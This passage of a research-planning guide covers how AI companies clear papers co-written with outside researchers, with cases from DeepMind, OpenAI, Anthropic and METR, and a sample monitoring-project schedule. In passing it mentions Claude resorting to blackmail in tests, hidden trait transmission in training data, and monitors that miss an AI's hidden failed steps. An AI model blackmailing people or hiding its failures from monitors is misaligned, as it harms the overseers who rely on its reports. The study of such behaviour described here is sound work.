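In practice, a weaker right can work like a stronger one. If the contract treats every result as confidential information, a company with the right to redact can block the paper. A right to delay publication with no end date has the same effect. Even if the company can only comment, a professor who needs its data for the next project may feel strong pressure to accept what it suggests.

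### How long will a university wait?

Universities generally accept a short delay but resist a veto. Stanford's policy on openness in research lets a sponsor delay publication for up to 90 days to file patents or to review and comment on the manuscript. The university agrees only if, at the start, it has no reason to expect the sponsor to suppress the paper or impose substantive changes.

American universities also have a legal reason to refuse a veto. Export controls restrict the sharing of some technical information with foreigners, including foreign students on campus, but they exempt fundamental research that the researchers are free to publish. A university can lose this exemption if it gives a sponsor the right to block publication, though a brief check for patents or the sponsor's secrets doesn't affect it.

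A ninety-day delay is modest to a patent lawyer but longer than a mentorship program. For each of three paper deadlines, the table shows the last day a team could send the company a finished draft if the company uses all the time it has.

| Paper deadline | 30-day review | 60-day review | 90-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, May 6, 2026 | April 6 | March 7 | February 5 |
| ICLR, September 25, 2026 | August 26 | July 27 | June 27 |
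| ICML, January 22, 2027 | December 23 | November 23 | October 24 |

MATS participants who started on June 1, 2026 would have needed a finished draft by June 27, less than four weeks into the program, to get through a 90-day review before the ICLR deadline.

Suppose the team sent the draft on August 21, the last day of the program. A 30-day review would end on September 20, five days before the ICLR deadline. A 60-day review would end on October 20 and a 90-day review on November 19. In either case, the team would have to wait until January to submit to ICML, 17 weeks later than with a 30-day review.

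The team could submit before the company clears the paper, but this is risky, especially at ICLR, where even a withdrawn paper stays online. NeurIPS is more private, but its reviewers still read the paper, and sending them confidential material may already break the agreement.

### Google DeepMind's six-month embargo

Google DeepMind is the best-known case of a company tightening clearance. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the lab had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The report relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

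*Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) summarizes the newspaper's report that researchers now needed several approvals before publishing, and that some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI, which produces text or images, had to wait six months. Three former DeepMind scientists said the company was reluctant to release work that might help competitors or make its Gemini model look worse than rival models.

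DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to the scientists' account retold in Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that the company wanted to avoid appearing "hostile" and didn't let researchers publish some papers at all. One anonymous researcher called a ban on publishing a "career killer".

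DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. It acknowledged that the policy had changed, so the dispute is mainly about why it changed and by how much.

All of these articles draw on one newspaper investigation, so they don't confirm one another. The scientists were anonymous, and some had left the company, perhaps unhappily. But the accounts of seven insiders are fairly good evidence that the rules became stricter. They are weaker evidence of how often DeepMind blocked a paper for showing Gemini in a bad light, since a researcher may not know every reason for a refusal.

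An embargo of this length would disrupt a joint project more than any of the review periods above. If a team finished a paper on May 6, 2026 and the six-month embargo started that day, it could not release the paper until November 6. The team would miss both NeurIPS and ICLR, submit to ICML in January and get a decision on May 3, 2027, almost a year after finishing.

The stricter publication rules may also have made DeepMind less attractive to researchers. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites figures from the data firm Zeki on research and advanced-engineering hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East. DeepMind's share of them was 49% in 2022–23 but only 18.6% three years later. Zeki's founder said the decline coincided with the stricter rules.

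Publication rules are probably only a small part of the explanation. Current and former staff also told Nolan about low morale, large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, and the appeal of stock in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public. Nolan's article describes the 2025 rules and doesn't report that DeepMind has relaxed them. But Demis Hassabis handed daily control of the lab to Koray Kavukcuoglu in August 2026, so a team with a DeepMind co-author should ask what the current rules are.

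### What former OpenAI staff describe

Brundage, one of OpenAI's senior advisers, explained his departure in October 2024 in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*. He wrote that so many people examined the company's output from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about. He had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication policy and thought it reasonable for a company to have some limits, but for him they had "become too much".

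Brundage, who worked on policy, thought policy research was more likely than technical safety work to be better done outside a company. An OpenAI spokesperson said in a statement quoted by Quartz that the company fully supported his decision to pursue his research elsewhere.

In December 2025, four anonymous sources told Wired that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI could do to the economy. At least two members of its economic research team had left partly for this reason, according to the excerpt in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. OpenAI said it had only expanded the team's scope.

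One of the two was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025. In an internal farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Wired got the quotation second-hand from its sources. Landymore's *Closed Book* covers the same report, including a memo in which OpenAI executive Jason Kwon argued that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects.

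Tom Cunningham now works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. His staff profile there lists research he co-authored at OpenAI on how people use ChatGPT, so his former team was able to publish some of its work.

Two other former employees gave anonymous accounts to a MATS participant in 2025. A policy researcher said approval had come to involve more hurdles, and that it was much harder to publish work that raised a problem without offering a solution. A former member of Superalignment, a safety team that OpenAI has since disbanded, said the team had mostly been free to publish. Together, these accounts suggest that clearance was stricter for policy and economics than for technical safety, but they come from very few people and describe different years.

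OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. One of the researchers, Tomek Korbak, said he had been told the reason was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Another, Mikita Balesni, believed the three had lost their jobs for putting safety before the company's interests.

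Whichever account is right, an outside partner shouldn't press a company co-author for a dataset or draft that the company hasn't cleared. The co-author could lose their job over it, which is a bigger loss than the paper the professor might have to give up.

### Anthropic's pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR

Anthropic has tried much narrower terms. In August 2026, it described a pilot in which outside researchers designed their own studies of how people use its Claude models. The partners were METR, Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, and Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab.

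The contracts let Anthropic review papers for four things: user privacy, information that could help people violate its usage policies, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. Otherwise the partners were free to publish, even if their findings were inconvenient for the company. "Confidential information" is the vaguest of the four, since a company could apply it to many embarrassing facts about a product. The explicit promise about inconvenient findings makes that harder to do. Anthropic doesn't describe any disagreement that tested the promise.

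Anthropic kept far more control over the data than over the conclusions. According to its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), each partner wrote questions about the conversations, such as what task the user was working on. Anthropic's staff helped adapt the questions to its analysis tool, and its legal and privacy teams reviewed them. Claude then answered the questions for about 250,000 conversations per partner. For open-ended questions, the tool grouped similar answers, and Claude described each group.

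The researchers received only these descriptions and the counts. The conversations stayed on Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic's staff read every cluster before passing it on. Its Societal Impacts team had the final say on what to share. The table shows how much of the open-ended output the company altered or removed.

| Partner | Share of clusters | Share of conversations in those clusters |
|---|---|---|
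| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Anthropic said it shared most of the evidence of misuse and redacted only descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards. It gave the partners a brief reason each time. The Oxford figures leave out one question. Anthropic removed all the answers to that question because it strongly suspected that bad wording had produced misleading clusters.

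The effect of removing a few percent of the material depends on the study's subject. A Stanford study of how people work with AI found that people delegated consequential tasks in over half of conversations. Removing some descriptions of safeguard evasion probably had little effect on that result, but the same rule would remove most of the evidence from a study of how users evade safeguards.

The partners also couldn't check Claude's labels against the conversations. Anthropic warns that Claude will find a fault in almost every conversation if a question forces it to name one, and that its cluster descriptions sometimes "assume the worst". Researchers could test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations, where they could read the originals. But some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude data, because WildChat users are more casual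 than Claude users. A conference reviewer might reasonably ask for a hand-checked sample, which the partners couldn't supply.

Anthropic did publish the exact outputs its partners received, so anyone can check the partners' analysis of them. It also had privacy specialists at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from the data, and they failed.

The pilot was slow. The partnerships began in February 2026 and used conversations from April and May. The partners had about 60 days to analyze the results and share a first write-up. Anthropic asked them to correct parts of their description of its tool but left the findings to them. When Anthropic announced the pilot, Stanford's write-up was available, but Oxford and METR were still working on theirs. A participant in a twelve-week program could hardly have completed such a project.

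Not every professor can expect these terms. Anthropic chose groups it already knew and trusted, and paid for the analysis. It hopes to expand the program but found the pilot resource-intensive. It would be easy to copy the four limits on review into another contract but harder to find the staff time.

### Redacted evidence in METR's assessment

METR got deeper access to Anthropic for a different project, in which the company had broader redaction rights. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

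Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and to say whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing information. It could also freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

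Anthropic's redactions didn't prevent criticism. The company had published its risk report in August. METR agreed in a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The redactions make the main estimate hard for outsiders to judge. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment about which is best.

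A regulator or donor may accept a report that withholds some of the data, because METR has seen the evidence and explains what is missing. A conference reviewer probably wouldn't, since outsiders can't reproduce an estimate from data they aren't allowed to see. An academic who joined such a project could help write an important report and still have no paper to submit.

AI companies can clear this kind of work without heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR (2026) had earlier reviewed an Anthropic report whose public version omitted five passages. The speed of a company's own research is probably more commercially sensitive than what either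 review covered.

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. Anthropic wants evaluators to see this information and publish their reasoned conclusions instead. This can make a company more accountable, but it doesn't solve the problem for an academic who must also publish the evidence.

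### Company-run fellowships

Anthropic and OpenAI also run fellowships for outside researchers. Anthropic has aimed for its fellows to produce a public output, such as a paper submission, and they have worked mainly with open models and publicly available interfaces. OpenAI asks researchers in its Safety Fellowship to produce a substantial output, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. It gives them credits for using its models but no access to its internal systems.

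Under both sets of terms, a fellow can do most of the work without confidential material, so the company should have little to redact. But the fellow can't study the internal data that makes a company partner most valuable. OpenAI's list of possible outputs is also broader, so a fellow who needs a thesis chapter should agree early that the output will be a paper.

A company may encourage a fellow to publish without promising to clear the paper by a certain date. Even a mentor who is a co-author may need the company's permission to publish. Before accepting a place, an applicant should ask who has to approve the paper, how many days they have to decide, and whether the company can block it after the fellowship ends.

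### Legitimate secrets and selective release

Privacy is the strongest reason for a company to withhold data. People who told a chatbot about a bankruptcy or an illness didn't agree to appear in a paper, and researchers can usually study them as a group. Security can be almost as strong a reason. Publishing a working method for getting past a model's safeguards can lead to harm within hours, while waiting until the company fixes the weakness only delays the paper.

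Redactions that protect commercial secrets are harder to judge. Anthropic wanted to avoid accelerating other developers. People who worry that AI is advancing too fast may welcome that, but withholding the information also protects the company's lead. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered, because the redacted passages would look the same either way.

Withholding papers because of their findings is more damaging. Suppose researchers run ten sound studies of a company's safety monitor, and it works in six and fails in four. If the company clears all six favorable papers but only one of the others, the monitor will appear to work in six of seven studies (86%) instead of six of ten (60%). The published papers would overstate how often the monitor works even if each one were accurate. Peer review can't correct this, because referees never see the missing papers.

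This is why the allegations about Gemini's weaknesses and OpenAI's economic research are more serious than the six-month embargo alone. An embargo that applied to every paper on a topic would slow the field down without biasing it. Anthropic's pilot had a partial safeguard against bias because the company's lawyers approved the research questions before anyone knew the answers. Anthropic's staff saw the results before deciding what to redact, but they had to explain each redaction to the researchers.

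Company researchers may leave work unpublished because they don't think a paper is worth the time, so unpublished work isn't always evidence of suppression. Two senior Anthropic researchers, asked privately in 2023 and 2025, said that teams weigh a paper's usefulness against its downsides. The one asked in 2025 described researchers as generally very free to publish.

Openness can also bring a company bad press. When Anthropic reported that Claude had resorted to blackmail in tests, many news stories presented this as a problem specific to Claude. A rival that ran the same test and didn't publish the results would have avoided that coverage.

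Companies can also share safety findings privately, for example through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. This might warn other developers faster than a conference would, with less risk of helping attackers, but the student who found the problem would still need something to publish.

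## How can one project serve both partners?

A team can often give each partner a usable output from the same experiments if it plans both outputs at the start. It can schedule milestones around conference deadlines, publish the work in two forms, divide the writing, or find funding for the months after a program ends. Each of these arrangements requires someone to work extra hours.

### Building a program around a paper

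LASR Labs, a full-time research program in London, requires every team to submit a paper. Its next round runs from January 11 to April 9, 2027. Participants spend the first week judging possible projects, then form teams of three or four and have twelve weeks to write and submit. At 40 hours a week, that is 1,440 to 1,920 hours per paper, compared with 480 for a MATS participant working alone. The drawback for participants is that they share credit for the paper with their teammates.

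LASR accepts a preprint or workshop paper as the result, so a team doesn't have to wait for a conference. LASR teams still had three papers in the main program of NeurIPS 2025, and NeurIPS selected one of them for a talk. Calculating a success rate would require knowing how many teams tried.

Committing to a paper in the first weeks also makes it harder to change direction. Most MATS participants hosted by the Alignment Research Center work on several projects during their stay. That is a reasonable way to do theoretical research, but a PhD student who joined them couldn't count on any one project becoming a thesis chapter.

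### Publishing twice, or dividing the writing

Dual publication means releasing the same work as both a forum post and a paper. The post gets the result to safety researchers quickly, and the paper gives the academics something a committee will count.

The work of producing both a paper and a forum post depends mainly on which comes first. Summarizing a finished paper for a forum should take a day or two, because the figures and claims already exist. Turning a post into a paper took 109 to 149 hours in the one case with logged time. A funder can pay for some of this work, such as editing and formatting, but an editor can't supply missing experiments. One group spent a couple of thousand dollars on editing to turn a long series of forum posts into a report, and another researcher paid about $200 to have a post converted to LaTeX.

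The partners can also split the writing, with the nonprofit researcher writing the post and the academics writing the paper. Each then writes for readers they know. The two texts could end up making different claims, so both sides should work from one list of results and check each other's drafts.

### Paying for the months afterward

MATS pays participants $7,680 a month during an extension. A six-month extension costs $46,080 per person, excluding compute, for about 1,040 hours of work. The program's donors pay for this, but participants also give up whatever else they could have done with that time.

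A smaller reserve would solve part of the problem. Sixty hours for answering reviewers would cost about $2,700 at the same rate, which a nonprofit or professor could set aside at the start.

SPAR projects can also continue past three months if the mentor can find the time. Mentoring takes between 26 and 130 hours over a normal round.

In the table, the hours for the milestones, the forum summary and the divided writing are rough estimates.

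| Arrangement | Problem it solves | Extra hours | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestones set to deadlines | The program ends with no paper | 40 to 60 for an early short draft | Participants |
| Forum summary of a finished paper | Safety researchers wait months for the result | 8 to 16 | Whoever writes the summary |
| Paper based on a forum post | The academics get no formal credit | 109 to 149 in one case | The paper's authors |
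| One partner writes each version | Neither partner knows both audiences | 15 to 25, mostly for the post and cross-checking | The nonprofit researcher |
| Six-month extension | Nobody has paid time to finish or answer reviewers | About 1,040 | The program's donors |

### Subliminal learning, from preprint to *Nature*

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted an AI model to love owls and had it write number sequences. They then trained a second copy of the original model on those numbers, and it came to prefer owls too. Harmful tendencies spread the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

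The eight authors were a typical mix for a joint project. The first two, Alex Cloud and Minh Le, were in Anthropic's fellowship program. The others came from Anthropic itself, the nonprofits Truthful AI and the Alignment Research Center, Warsaw University of Technology, and UC Berkeley. Cloud and Le contributed equally and ordered their names at random.

The preprint is dated July 20, 2025, according to Language Log's *Like learning physics by watching Einstein do yoga*. Two days later, Cloud and colleagues published a summary on Anthropic's research blog. They also posted it on the Alignment Forum, with links to the paper and code. The summary covers the main experiments and describes a mathematical theorem that helps explain them, but leaves the details to the paper.

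*Nature* published the journal version on April 15, 2026, almost nine months after the preprint, according to Nature Asia. It appeared under a new title, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. A summary titled *Subliminal Learning* on DAIR.AI's teaching site lists new experiments, a replication on Google's Gemma models and a longer discussion of safety in the journal version.

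One of the additions weakened a central claim. According to the forum summary, the effect occurs only when both models share the same base model. In the journal version, the researchers also found it in small image-recognition networks that started from different weights, and Nature Asia describes it as occurring mainly between matching models. Someone who read only the 2025 post would learn a stricter rule than the researchers now support. A team that publishes twice should set aside an hour or two to correct the post when the paper changes.

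This arrangement served everyone fairly well. Safety researchers could read the result within days, and the fellows and the university authors got a journal article. But few projects are published in *Nature*, and somebody had to run the new experiments long after the summary had reached its main audience.

### A plan for a project starting in January 2027

In another version of the earlier project on whether one AI model can detect when another hides failed steps in its coding work, the PhD student joins MATS's winter round, which ends on April 10. The nonprofit researcher mentors the student, and the professor advises from the university.

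No conference or program prescribes the plan in the table. It combines published dates with assumed working hours.

| Date | Step | Who needs it most | Student's hours since the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 19 | Sign a one-page agreement and start | Everyone | – |
| February 12 | Early result: how often one monitor misses hidden failures | Mentor and professor | 152 |
| February 26 | Three-page internal memo | Nonprofit | 80 |
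| March 12 | Decide whether to stop at a forum post | Everyone | 80 |
| April 9 | Finish a four-page workshop paper | Student | 160 |
| April 28 | Release a preprint and forum summary | Nonprofit | 104 |
| May 6 | Submit to NeurIPS | Student and professor | 48 |
| July 22 to August 3 | Answer reviewers | Student and professor | 60 |
| September 24 | Receive the decision | Student and professor | – |

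The NeurIPS dates are from 2026, because NeurIPS's *Future Meetings* lists the 2027 conference only as "Europe". If the deadline moves a week earlier, the team will still have a complete paper, since the preprint is due on April 28. The early release also gives readers eight days to point out errors that the authors can still correct in the submission.

The ICML deadline and the short-paper date in ICLR's *Call for Workshops* are too early, since both fall within two weeks of the student's arrival.

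The memo lets the mentor act on the result before the student has to defend it in public. If an AI company is about to rely on a similar monitor, the mentor can send it the memo in February, with a warning that the miss rate may change. The student can reuse much of the memo in the research plan for MATS.

By March 12 the student has spent two weeks repeating the experiments. The team should go on to a conference paper only if the repeats produced a similar miss rate and a named person has agreed to answer reviewers in July. The team should also ask whether the project is big enough, since ICLR tells first-time authors that a typical paper takes significantly more work than a course project, or than an AI agent could do alone.

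If the answer is no, the student spends a week on the forum post and has three weeks left for another question. If only the mentor wants to stop, the student and professor can continue without further help from the nonprofit. It is much better to discover this disagreement in March than in the last week of April.

If the student continues to the conference, they will have worked a total of 624 hours by May 6. That is about two thirds of the 960 hours assumed earlier for a broad paper on deception detectors, so the team has to keep the scope small. The team might test four ways of hiding a failure on two model families. A second student could widen the study but would also need to be listed as an author.

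The workshop paper's deadline is uncertain. In 2026, ICML workshop deadlines fell between late April and early May. The 2027 workshops are on August 5 and 6, almost four weeks later in the year than in 2026, so their deadlines may be later too. A team that misses them could try the NeurIPS workshops, for which the suggested submission date in 2026 was August 29.

On the 2026 calendar, discussion with NeurIPS reviewers would end on August 3, two days before the ICML workshops open in Rio de Janeiro. The student may have to run experiments for the NeurIPS reviewers while traveling to present the short version.

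A six-month MATS extension would probably run from around April 24 to late October, long enough to cover the reviews and the decision. But it would leave a two-week gap just before the NeurIPS deadline. This student may have a university stipend for those weeks, while an independent participant would need savings or a small grant.

A fast team could instead submit to COLM, the Conference on Language Modeling. In 2026, its submission deadline was March 31 and it announced decisions on July 8 (COLM, 2026). If the dates are the same in 2027, the student would have ten weeks to finish a paper but would do nearly all the work during the program. The decision would come eleven weeks before NeurIPS's. The team would have to start its baselines in February, before it knew whether the first result was reliable.

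### What should the agreement settle?

A one-page agreement can prevent many of these disputes. No conference requires one, and the terms here are only a suggestion for this project.

- The nonprofit will get a memo by February 26 and a forum summary by April 28. The academics will get a paper ready for NeurIPS by May 6, unless the team decides on March 12 to stop.
- The student will be first author and the mentor last, if both do the work they have promised. The team will check the list again on April 26, before it closes.
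- Nobody will publish results before March 12. The mentor may privately warn a developer about a serious weakness at any time.
- On the first day, each partner will name any company or funder that has to approve a draft, and how long it can take. With a 30-day review, the team would have to finish the preprint by March 29.
- The student will answer reviewers from July 22 to August 3. The professor will pay for computing, and the mentor will keep five hours free.
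- Anyone who leaves will hand over code, data and notes within a week. The others may finish and publish the work, and the person who left can still be an author if they read and approve the final version.

The agreement must also name who makes the decision on March 12. In the largest group of mentors at MATS, each project has a primary mentor who is the main decision-maker on key milestones. A professor whose student needs the paper may not accept that arrangement. The easiest compromise is probably to let either side continue alone, provided the nonprofit keeps the test environment available.

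A page signed by colleagues can't override an employment contract or a confidentiality agreement, but it is useful because it reveals disagreements while the project is still easy to change.

### When the plan doesn't work

Sensitive findings can delay every release. Suppose the student finds a trick that hides failures from monitors in several commercial products. NeurIPS expects authors who expose a security vulnerability to follow the disclosure procedures of the system's owner. The team would then have to wait for companies that never signed the project agreement. It could publish the monitors' miss rate without describing the trick, but reviewers might reject a result they couldn't reproduce. Repeating the study on an open model with a similar weakness might make the paper publishable, though an attacker could learn from that version too.

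Purely conceptual work is harder to divide into stages. The monitoring project can report one experiment in February and add baselines in April, but half an argument may be useless. The partners may also find late in the project that someone else has already made the argument better. One researcher regretted putting a conceptual paper on arXiv after learning that other people's work had already superseded it.

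For this kind of project, the team should normally stop at the post and write a paper only if the academic partner wants to turn the post into one. NeurIPS has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, and this gives conceptual work a formal outlet. In 2026 the track had the same deadline and decision date as the main track, so submitting there was no faster.

Other results lose their value before the reviews arrive. If the team tests a monitor on one company's model and the company replaces that model in June, the miss rate may no longer matter by September. The paper has a better chance if it explains why monitors miss certain failures and shows the same pattern in several models. ICLR asks experienced authors for their "slow science" and most complete work. A nonprofit that only needs to know whether to trust this monitor until the next release should take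 the memo and the post, and the student should choose a different question for the thesis.
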